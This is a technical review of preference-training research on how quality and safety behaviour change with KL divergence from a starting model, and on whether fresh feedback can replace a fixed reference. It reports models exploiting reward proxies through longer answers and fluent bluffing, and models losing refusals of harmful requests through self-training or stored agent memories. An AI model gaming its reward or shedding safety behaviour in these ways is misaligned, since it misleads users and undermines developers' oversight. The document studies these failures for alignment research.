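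Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score over the starting policy, one for best-of-$n$ sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy, and larger proxies have a smaller $b$. Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under the second, quality returns to its starting level at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they then tested it at $n=60{,}000$.

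Some of these results support using distance as a warning sign. For a given proxy, the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, not on the strength of the KL penalty during training. The gold score also peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

But reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling to get the same gain. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much optimisation different methods apply. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. This complicates the debate about references, because training with a fixed reference and with a refreshed one are different methods, and their quality need not peak at the same distance from the starting checkpoint.

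PPO's implicit penalty, which holds each update near a recent policy, seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty for moving away from the initial policy. This favours a moving reference policy, but Gao and colleagues say they don't know why it happened and warn that their results on the penalty may be sensitive to training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* repeats the experiment for DPO, IPO and SLiC, which have no separate reward model. SLiC's loss falls to zero once the margin on a pair is wide enough. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, at seven values of $\beta$ and always with a fixed reference. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

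For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. Runs with a weak penalty performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL kept rising.

The size of the hump depended on the model and the loss. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values and began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Staying close to the reference did not prevent shortcuts. When the researchers regressed each response's log-ratio on its length, length explained more of the variation at small KL budgets than at large ones. Still, distance was more informative than the loss or the accuracy on preference labels. Within a given model size, neither predicted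 well which checkpoint produced the best summaries.

### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

The variable $d$ comes from work at Anthropic by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that the reward rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Their penalty towards the initial policy had a weight of only 0.001 and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. They suspected that it was unnecessary.

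Their explanation is that, for small changes to a policy, reward changes in proportion to the change while KL grows with its square. The tilt makes this exact in one case. If rewards under $\pi_0$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a tilt of $c$ raises the mean reward by $c\sigma^2$ and costs $c^2\sigma^2/2$ nats, so

$$\text{gain}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first standard deviation of reward costs half a nat. Two cost 2 nats and four cost 8.

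This relation concerns the proxy reward, so a straight line does not show that quality is still rising. To find where the proxy and quality diverge, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into halves and trained a separate preference model on each. They optimised policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model's scores were lower. Ratings from human workers improved during training but did not match the gains that the preference models predicted.

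### The safe distance is not a constant

If quality peaks at some distance, a developer wants to know where. Gao and colleagues found that fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless and that more data helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

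$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The argument treats each response as having an independent, normally distributed reward. Comparisons carry no information about responses that appear in none of them. The most that $M$ comparisons can do is identify the best of the $2M$ or fewer responses that they mention, and choosing the best of $n$ options costs about $\log n$ nats. Movement beyond roughly $\log M$ therefore has nothing to gain from the data and some risk of exploiting the proxy's errors. (The full bound replaces $M$ by $pM$, where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.)

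The budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons increase it by about 2.3 nats. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6 and the predicted gain by only 40%.

They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then measured the peak gold score on 128 new prompts with 8,192 sampled responses each. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is right. For the larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, the square root fitted better. Linear growth in $M$ fitted badly in every case. They reweighted samples from a fixed reference model throughout, without training a policy or using human labels.

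The quality of the reward matters as well as the quantity of data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares policies trained on an ordinary proxy reward with policies trained on a pessimistic one, which errs towards low scores. With the ordinary proxy and no KL penalty, the policy moved far from the reference and did poorly against human-written responses. With the pessimistic reward, a policy at a large KL did well. This is the clearest support for refreshing the reference, since it shows that a policy can move far from its starting point and still perform well.

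Individual runs are noisy too. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots the final reward-model score against KL from the supervised policy for runs with different penalties, and the points do not form a monotonic curve.

Practice has split along these lines. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook since updated to cover 2026, most implementations still penalise KL from a reference policy. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, drops the penalty. It argues that long chains of reasoning take the model far from its starting point anyway, and its reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. That is a fair argument about quality on problems with checkable answers, but it doesn't address behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

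Refreshing the reference does not remove the hump by itself. *ARMOR* (2026) took models at the point where over-optimization sets in, made the best model so far the new reference, and continued training with a KL penalty towards it. The penalty was not enough to keep training both stable and improving. The paper attributes this to the direction of the KL, which does not penalize a policy for dropping good responses. Its curves show divergence from the new reference, not from $\pi_0$.

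*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that train on their own outputs over many rounds. Performance improves in early rounds, levels off and then degrades. The paper predicts the decline from how much new information each round's data contains compared with the previous round's, a measure that does not involve $\pi_0$.

These results suggest that, for a given method, model and reward, quality eventually falls as distance grows, and does so smoothly enough to predict. The distance at which the decline starts depends on all three, so a cap in nats that suits one project is little help in choosing one for the next.

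### The judges may share the errors

Nearly all the curves above come from automatic judges, which probably overrate models far from the starting checkpoint. A judge that makes the same errors as the training signal will show the peak too late or not at all. Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies had the same architecture and were trained for the same task. They note that reward models may be substantially correlated, and that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. For the DPO curves, the judge was GPT-4.

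In a set of test comparisons, Bai and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter preference model was confidently wrong on three. Each time it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the honest assistant said it didn't know how US presidential elections work, and the other gave a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. A policy that learned to bluff would score well with this model whatever its distance from the starting checkpoint.

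### Refusals after repeated self-training

Safety behaviour needs to be tested separately, and the most direct tests come from research on self-evolving models, which repeatedly train on tasks or data they generate themselves. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, ran two such algorithms on three small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. EVOL-RL has the model attempt reasoning problems and rewards each answer relative to the others in its group. Absolute Zero has one model alternately invent problems and solve them.

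All three models initially refused 96% to 99% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Within 200 training steps their refusal rates had fallen by 15 to 20 points, and after 500 steps they refused about 70% to 75%. Nothing in the training rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The training objectives, as written in the paper, do not penalise moving away from the starting model, and EVOL-RL's only constraint is a limit on how far each update may move from a recent version of the policy. In this report's terms, the centre moved and there was no fixed target. The curves plot refusals against training steps, so they do not establish how refusal varies with KL.

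Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found the same pattern in models that other groups had released. Models trained with Absolute Zero from 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen checkpoints scored lower on several safety benchmarks than those checkpoints. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model became less safe after training on planning tasks it had generated. They also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps, testing safety every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, which suggests that each stretch of training added to the decline. After self-training, a computer-use agent that had been through DPO carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

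Some of the Qwen checkpoints were base models with no preference training, so they had less safety behaviour to lose, and their results are weaker evidence about preserving it. The automatic judges are less of a concern here than in the quality curves. Training rewarded solving tasks and a separate classifier scored safety, so the reward and the classifier are unlikely to share errors.

These results weaken the argument that distance is harmless when the reward is accurate, because training against a correct answer key can still leave refusal unprotected. But they don't show that a fixed reference would have helped, since neither study repeated its runs with a penalty on output KL from $\pi_0$.

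Liu, Fu and Ho tested a different kind of fixed target. They used transcoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sparse set of interpretable features, to find the features that cause refusals, which were less than 2% of the total. They then penalised changes in those features relative to the starting model and let the others change freely. This preserved refusals better than adding a safety reward model did, with little loss of capability.

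The paper's theorem bounds the change in refusal probability by a constant times the square root of the anchor penalty, but it is only a rough guide. The penalty applies the KL formula to feature activations, which are not probabilities, and the paper gives the gradient for the KL in the opposite direction from the one it defines. The experimental result is stronger evidence, and it suggests that what a model stays close to matters more than its overall distance from the starting checkpoint.

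### Safety can change at almost any distance

An agent can become less safe without any weight updates. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model store strategies from past tasks in a memory over three rounds, with the weights frozen. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The KL between the model and $\pi_0$ on the same prompts would still have been exactly zero. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) traces similar failures to the form of the stored experience. Records of completed actions encourage an agent to act, even when those actions were benign.

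A model can also move far from its starting checkpoint and become safer. Bai and colleagues' models became much more truthful on TruthfulQA after moving up to about 100 nats. Their instructions told workers that lying isn't helpful, so the training signal rewarded honesty to some extent. Likewise, Wang and colleagues' models became safer with a moving reference policy because they were trained for safety. Bai and colleagues also saw training overshoot, when some earlier policies answered any mildly sensitive question with advice to seek professional help.

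Refusal does have a minimum price in nats, which shows how far KL can serve as an alarm. Sort the responses to harmful requests into refusals and everything else. By the two-group inequality behind the rare-event bound, a fall in refusals from 97% to 72% needs an average divergence on those requests of at least

$$0.28\,\ln\frac{0.28}{0.03}+0.72\,\ln\frac{0.72}{0.97}\approx 0.41\text{ nats}.$$

That is slightly less than the divergence of best-of-3 sampling, and a small fraction of what ordinary preference training produces. An average over all prompts would hide it, because if one prompt in a hundred is a harmful request and behavior on the others doesn't change, the overall divergence is 0.004 nats.

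So average KL, whether large or small, does not show whether a model has lost refusals. A developer who wants to use KL as a warning sign would need to measure it separately on harmful requests, where a value well under 0.4 nats would rule out a loss of this size. A higher value would still require a direct test, because rewording refusals also raises KL.

### Rare catastrophes

The claim that KL limits rare catastrophes rests only on the rare-event bound. Refusal tests can't be used to check that bound, because a few hundred prompts reveal only fairly common failures.

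The bound implies that harmful behavior stays somewhat rare in a policy close to $\pi_0$, but it does not imply that a policy far from $\pi_0$ is dangerous. It also gives no assurance of safety where $\pi_0$ is itself unsafe, as it was in the memory experiment once the stored strategies were in the prompt.

### An experiment at equal divergence

The studies above each hold part of the comparison that would separate the views.

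| Study | What training stayed close to | Results plotted against | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | a recent policy, sometimes also $\pi_0$ | KL from $\pi_0$ | none |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | $\pi_0$ | KL from $\pi_0$ | none |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | refreshed reference | KL from $\pi_0$ | harmlessness, within a combined score |
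| Liu, Fu and Ho | no fixed target | training steps | refusals |
| Shao and colleagues | no fixed target in the Absolute Zero runs | training steps | safety benchmarks |

Gorbatovski and colleagues came closest to answering this by comparing answers at equal KL. But their dialogue data included harmlessness labels, so harmlessness was a training target rather than something drift might have eroded. Their jailbreak attacks were also too strong to reveal a difference.

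A sharper version would start from one checkpoint that refuses harmful requests reliably and train it on comparisons about helpfulness only:

1. Train one group of models with $\pi_0$ as a frozen reference, at several small values of $\beta$. Train another with a refreshed reference and a larger $\beta$. A third could combine a moving centre with a fixed target.
2. Save checkpoints from every run at the same divergences from $\pi_0$, say 3, 10 and 30 nats per response, measured on samples from the trained model. Record the divergence on harmful requests separately, and the length of the responses.
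3. Test refusals, needless refusals of harmless requests, truthfulness, and resistance to attacks mild enough that some fail. Have people rate a sample of the answers, and use an automatic judge unrelated to the one that labelled the training data.
4. Repeat each run with several random seeds.

The test sets don't need to be large. About 430 prompts per model give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 95% and 90%. Most of the compute would go to the repeated runs.

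Exact training on an unchanged reward would make the frozen and refreshed groups identical at equal KL, so any gap would come from the path that training took. If the refreshed models kept their refusals as well as the frozen ones at every distance, a developer could refresh freely under a cap on total KL from $\pi_0$. If they lost more refusals, a frozen reference would be protecting something that total KL doesn't capture, and a cap could not replace it. If refusal rates varied more between seeds than between distances, KL from $\pi_0$ would be the wrong quantity to control, and developers would do better to anchor the safety behaviour directly.

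## Can new feedback each round replace a fixed reference?

Tilts add up across rounds when every round applies the same reward, but collecting new labels each round can change the reward. Labellers see what the current model writes, so they can mark down an exploit that the last round encouraged, and mistakes from different rounds may cancel instead of compounding. If so, new labels can replace a fixed reference, and the developer can update the reference policy freely.

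### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Split the reward of round $k$ into the true quality $u$ of a response, a bias $b$ that is the same in every round, and an error $e_k$ that is independent from one round to the next. After $K$ exact rounds with a refreshed reference, the summed exponent gives

$$\pi_K\propto\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[K\,(u+b)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k\Big]\right).$$

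After 100 rounds, quality and bias have each been added 100 times, while the independent errors typically add up to only ten times the size of a single error because they partly cancel.

Suppose one response is truly better than another by 1 point, and each round's labels measure that difference with a random error whose standard deviation is 2. The table gives the probability that the accumulated reward ranks the worse response higher. In the last column, a bias shared by all rounds accounts for a quarter of the error's variance.

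| Rounds | All errors independent | A quarter of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 22% |
| 16 | 2% | 18% |
| 64 | 0.003% | 16% |

New feedback soon produces the correct ranking if its errors are independent from round to round. But if even a modest part of the error is shared between rounds, the risk of a wrong ranking never falls below 16%, and the policy becomes more confident with each round on the pairs that stay wrong.

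A fixed reference caps both quality and bias but doesn't improve the ratio between them. It also makes old rewards fade, so fewer rounds contribute to the average. At $\tau/\eta=0.2$, the errors cancel only as well as they would over about nine equally weighted rounds. If the labels' errors are independent, a refreshed reference averages them better.

New labels also have an advantage that the sum does not show. Drift makes an exploit more common in the samples, so labellers are more likely to notice it. In the three-response example, 1,000 pairs sampled from the starting checkpoint contain the exploit about twice, so labellers could easily miss it. After three uncorrected rounds, 1,000 pairs contain it about 250 times. If labellers then give it its true value of $-1$, one more round cuts its share from 12% to 2% and raises average true quality from 0.48 to 0.81. No tilt on the uncorrected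 reward achieves much more than 0.48.

New feedback has to correct an exploit early. By round ten, only about 8 pairs in 1,000 compare a response that uses the exploit with one that doesn't, so labellers have few chances to show that they dislike it.

### New human labels

Two companies described repeated rounds of human labelling in detail, and neither relied on labels alone. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers compare responses from the best policy they could train, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new preference models and then new policies. They retrained the policy in each iteration instead of continuing from the last one, and they measured the KL penalty against the initial policy, so the tilt toward each round's reward didn't accumulate in the weights. Each new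 policy followed only the newest preference model, which the researchers had fitted to all the data so far, so later labels could outweigh earlier mistakes.

With a penalty weight of 0.001, though, the fixed reference did very little, so the experiment is close to a test of fresh labels alone. To check whether the gains came from extra data, Bai and colleagues compared two runs on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only their original data, and the other used equal parts of original data, best-of-$n$ samples and samples from the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

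The labels became harder to learn from as the responses improved. The final preference model correctly predicted 74% of the original comparisons, 70% of those from best-of-$n$ sampling and 67% of those from the online policies. The same amount of error matters more when two responses are nearly equal in quality. The researchers also worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs more alike, so they collected comparisons from several snapshots and several iterations at once.

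The same project's data had a flaw that more labels of the same kind would have repeated. For harmful requests, the researchers asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two responses, so that the conversation would keep probing the model's weaknesses. Beyond the first turn, the data therefore showed what to avoid but not what a good answer looks like. Flat refusals scored well, which helps explain why the model overshot into stock advice to seek professional help. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. In the longer term, the researchers planned to have workers pick the best response instead.

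Meta trained *Llama 2* (2023) in five successive versions and kept its reward models up to date with over 1.4 million comparisons of answers from the latest models. Up to the fourth version, training used no KL penalty. The developers sampled several answers per prompt from the most recent model, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned on those. After that, they added PPO with a KL penalty for moving away from what the paper calls the original policy, weighted at 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. PPO started from the checkpoint produced by the sampling stage, so this "original" policy may already have reflected earlier rounds.

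The third version was trained only on samples from the second. It improved overall but got worse at writing rhyming lines, which the developers noticed by reading its outputs. New labels and updated reward models had not prevented this loss. The developers then trained later versions on the best samples from all earlier rounds, and they report that this fixed the problem, but give no figures.

The clearest case of a moving reference with human labels is in a short passage of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) on training the model to read images. The developers kept only recent batches of human preferences, dropping those that no longer matched the current model. They found that updating the reference as a moving average every few steps, instead of freezing it, helped the model learn more from the data and do better in human evaluations. The DPO model also beat the supervised model it started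 from in every round. The passage gives no numbers, and human evaluations would not reveal a bias that evaluators share with the labellers.

### The same reward model every round

Human labelling is expensive, so most iterative recipes use one fixed reward model to label the new responses in every round. The labels therefore carry the same biases each time, the best documented of which is a preference for long answers.

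In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds. Each round used the latest checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference, and from the second round on that checkpoint also generated the responses. Scores from a 34-billion-parameter reward model, Starling-RM-34B, determined which responses were preferred. By the third round, answers averaged 5,600 characters, against about 2,000 for GPT-4. The model won 57.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons against GPT-4, but 45.5% after correction for length.

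Their fix adds 0.02 to a pair's predicted log-odds for each token by which the winner is longer. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, this term alone gives it a predicted 88% chance of winning, so training does little to raise its probability further. With the term added in rounds two and three, answers stayed near 2,000 characters and the length-corrected win rate reached 50.5%.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
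|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with length term | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

On Arena-Hard, a single round beat both three-round versions. The length term corrected a known bias, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics still fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Meanwhile, the reward model's average score for the model's own answers rose from $-5.28$ to $-4.31$.

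Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, found the same growth in length with a smaller judge, PairRM. They split a fixed amount of training data into different numbers of rounds. More rounds with less data in each gave better and more stable results, which they attribute to the updated reference and fresher responses, but length grew along with performance.

They looked for a cause in the pairs themselves. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the two responses in a pair averaged 0.86 when the model had written both and 0.64 when other models had written them. PairRM has trouble ranking answers that similar, and Shen and colleagues suspect that forcing a model to separate them makes its answers long and less informative. Their loss multiplies the reference's margin by $1+\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above zero:

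$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}]\big).$$

An added term keeps the winner's probability up. With both changes, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 46.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction, compared with 38.8% for self-play preference optimization, and gave slightly shorter answers.

When the reference is also the previous policy, the new factor makes the exact solution $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{1+\alpha}\,e^{r/\beta}$, leaving out the added term. The power on the current policy is above 1, so the old tilt grows by a factor of $1+\alpha$ every round before the new reward is added, whereas a fixed target uses a power below 1 and the old tilt fades. Long responses usually have lower probability than short ones, so sharpening the policy favours short answers, which probably explains part of the control over length. Any other bias in PairRM would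 compound faster than with an ordinary refresh.

A developer can also keep the new labels but discard the policy's accumulated shift away from the initial model. In a three-round experiment, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sampled responses from both the current and the initial model, labelled them with a fixed reward model, and trained on the data from all rounds so far. Each round of training restarted from the initial model, so the reward model's bias could carry over only through the data.

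### When the model judges itself

In self-rewarding training the model labels its own answers, so the labeller changes as the model does. This could make its errors either more varied or more alike. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the model's judging as well as its answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one eleven times. It then acts as a meta-judge, comparing pairs of its own gradings and picking the better one. All four rounds use DPO to train the model on pairs of answers, and the first two also train it on pairs of gradings.

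The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge seems to have helped. But on 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked consistently, the model's agreement with GPT-4 was 56% at the start and 57% after four rounds, barely above chance. Weak labels can still improve a model if their errors are mostly random, because those errors average out over thousands of pairs.

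The judge's systematic errors grew. When two gradings disagreed, the initial meta-judge preferred the more generous one 63% of the time, rising to 98% after one round of training. When the scores were equal, its rate of picking the first-placed grading rose from 48% to 88%. Training on its choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to tell good answers from better ones. The bias towards the first position persisted despite a correction for it, and the researchers say it held back the third round. Agreement with human rankings improved only at first.

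In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen and rejected answers in each pair became more alike over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The gap between their scores from an outside model shrank ninefold, and the trained model's internal representations of the two answers became much more similar.

Refreshing the reference restores a pair's weight in the DPO gradient, but that weight multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which a refresh can't restore. Wang and colleagues show that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the responses' representations. If the constant, which depends on the pair, stays bounded as the representations converge, the difference goes to zero and training stalls.

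Shen and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that similar pairs make the gradient too large. Both problems could come from the same change. If the true difference in quality between two answers shrinks ninefold while the judge's preference for length or polish stays the same, the labels mostly reflect that preference. A bias that was a fifth of the quality gap in the first round would be almost twice the gap by the last. The gradient may then be small and may also point the wrong way.

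Wang and colleagues use older and newer models to restore the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. They take the rejected answer from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. A temporary model, one training step ahead, can supply a better chosen answer. Two rounds of this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.9% for four rounds of self-rewarding with about the same amount of computation. Changing only the rejected answers reached 25.7% after four rounds, so most of the gain came from using the initial model.

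Here, the initial model's answers are the rejected examples and the latest model is the reference, so training pushes the policy away from the starting checkpoint, whereas a fixed reference would keep it close. This keeps the learning signal strong but doesn't protect against drift. Replacing the self-judge with an outside 13-billion-parameter model also clearly improved results, both with and without the new method, while a 6-billion-parameter model did about as well as the self-judge.

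### A reference merged from earlier rounds

*TPMM-DPO*, published in May 2026, comes closest to testing the effect of random errors over several rounds with a moving reference. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 10,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then ran three rounds of DPO at $\beta=0.1$. The first round used 12,000 human-labelled pairs. In later rounds, the current model wrote new answers and a reward model, UltraRM-13B, ranked them. The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in a random 10% of pairs.

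GPT-4.1-nano compared each model's answers with those of the supervised model. Plain iterative DPO, with the previous policy as the reference, won 56.8% of comparisons after the first round, 61.5% after the second and 59.7% after the third. On prompts from a different dataset, the win rate fell more sharply in the third round, from 57.4% to 51.1%. With about 1,000 test prompts in each set, the smaller drop could be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't.

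The proposed method replaces the previous policy with a merged reference, a weighted average of the parameters of all the checkpoints so far. It learns the weights that make the mixture best at separating the labelled winners from the losers, and adds an entropy bonus to keep the mixture from settling on one checkpoint. The final win rate was 68.4% with the bonus and 63.0% without it, when the mixture tended to collapse onto a single model. A simple average of the checkpoints gave 63.7%.

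The researchers also varied the share of flipped labels. The table gives win rates against the supervised model. The two methods are identical in round one.

| Labels flipped | Round 1, both | Plain, round 2 | Plain, round 3 | Merged, round 2 | Merged, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
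| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

The extremes fit the analysis of shared and independent errors. When 50% of the labels are wrong, they are pure noise, and the policy stays about as good as it began. At 70%, most labels are wrong in every round, which amounts to a shared bias, and plain DPO gets worse each round. Merging slows that decline but doesn't reverse it. At 0%, plain DPO was still improving in the third round.

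The results with 10% and 30% of labels flipped are harder to explain. The flips are independent and most labels are right, so the errors should cancel, yet plain DPO declined in the last round. This is probably because DPO gives extra weight to mislabelled pairs late in a round. Exact updates on unlimited data would not have this problem.

The merged reference partly restores a fixed one because the mixture can include the starting checkpoint. Treat averaging parameters as averaging log-probabilities, and suppose the reference is an equal mixture of the starting checkpoint and every later policy. With a constant reward, the tilt after $K$ exact rounds is then

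$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1K\right)$$

instead of $K/\beta$. After three rounds it is $1.8/\beta$ instead of $3/\beta$, and after a hundred it is $5.2/\beta$ instead of $100/\beta$. The tilt still has no limit, because the starting checkpoint's share of the mixture shrinks as checkpoints accumulate. Reserving a quarter of the mixture for the starting checkpoint in every round, and giving the rest to the latest policy, would stop the tilt at $4/\beta$. The learned weights guarantee no such share, and since they come from the same noisy labels, a bias in the labels can influence them too.

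Less drift may not explain the whole gain. The simple average should limit drift more than a mixture that favours recent checkpoints, yet it did worse than the learned weights. Merging also helped by 7 points even when no labels were flipped. Averaging parameters often makes models more robust for reasons unrelated to preference training. The study has no run that kept the supervised model as the reference throughout, so we can't tell whether merging beats that older solution. It also tested only one 3-billion-parameter model over three rounds. The reward model that labels later rounds also supplies the study's "gold" reward, so only GPT-4.1-nano's judgments could reveal its mistakes.

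### What labels can and cannot correct

New feedback can replace a fixed reference when the labellers' mistakes change from round to round and the paired responses still differ meaningfully. A developer can work towards both by rotating labellers and reward models, rewriting the instructions when a habit appears, and including responses from older checkpoints in the comparisons. Anthropic's online rounds come closest to this, but even there workers' ratings fell short of the preference models' predictions. Using one reward model to label every round doesn't meet the first condition, however many new responses it scores. A model that judges its own responses can fail both, as its biases grow stronger and its responses become more alike.

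New feedback each round still misses some errors. If both responses in every pair have the same flaw, the labels can't penalize it. If the flaw appears only on prompts outside the training set, nobody labels it. A model can lose its refusals this way while it trains on reasoning problems. Rare harms are hard to catch even in large datasets. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons contain about 2.8 million responses, so a harm that occurs once in a million responses would appear about three times. Audits of each new policy are limited by sample size in the same way.

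Such errors can become more common over successive rounds. If confident phrasing wins comparisons and tends to accompany a flaw that labellers cannot see, every round that rewards the phrasing also spreads the flaw, even if labellers' other mistakes are independent. A penalty towards $\pi_0$ slows this spread, whether or not anyone has identified the flaw.
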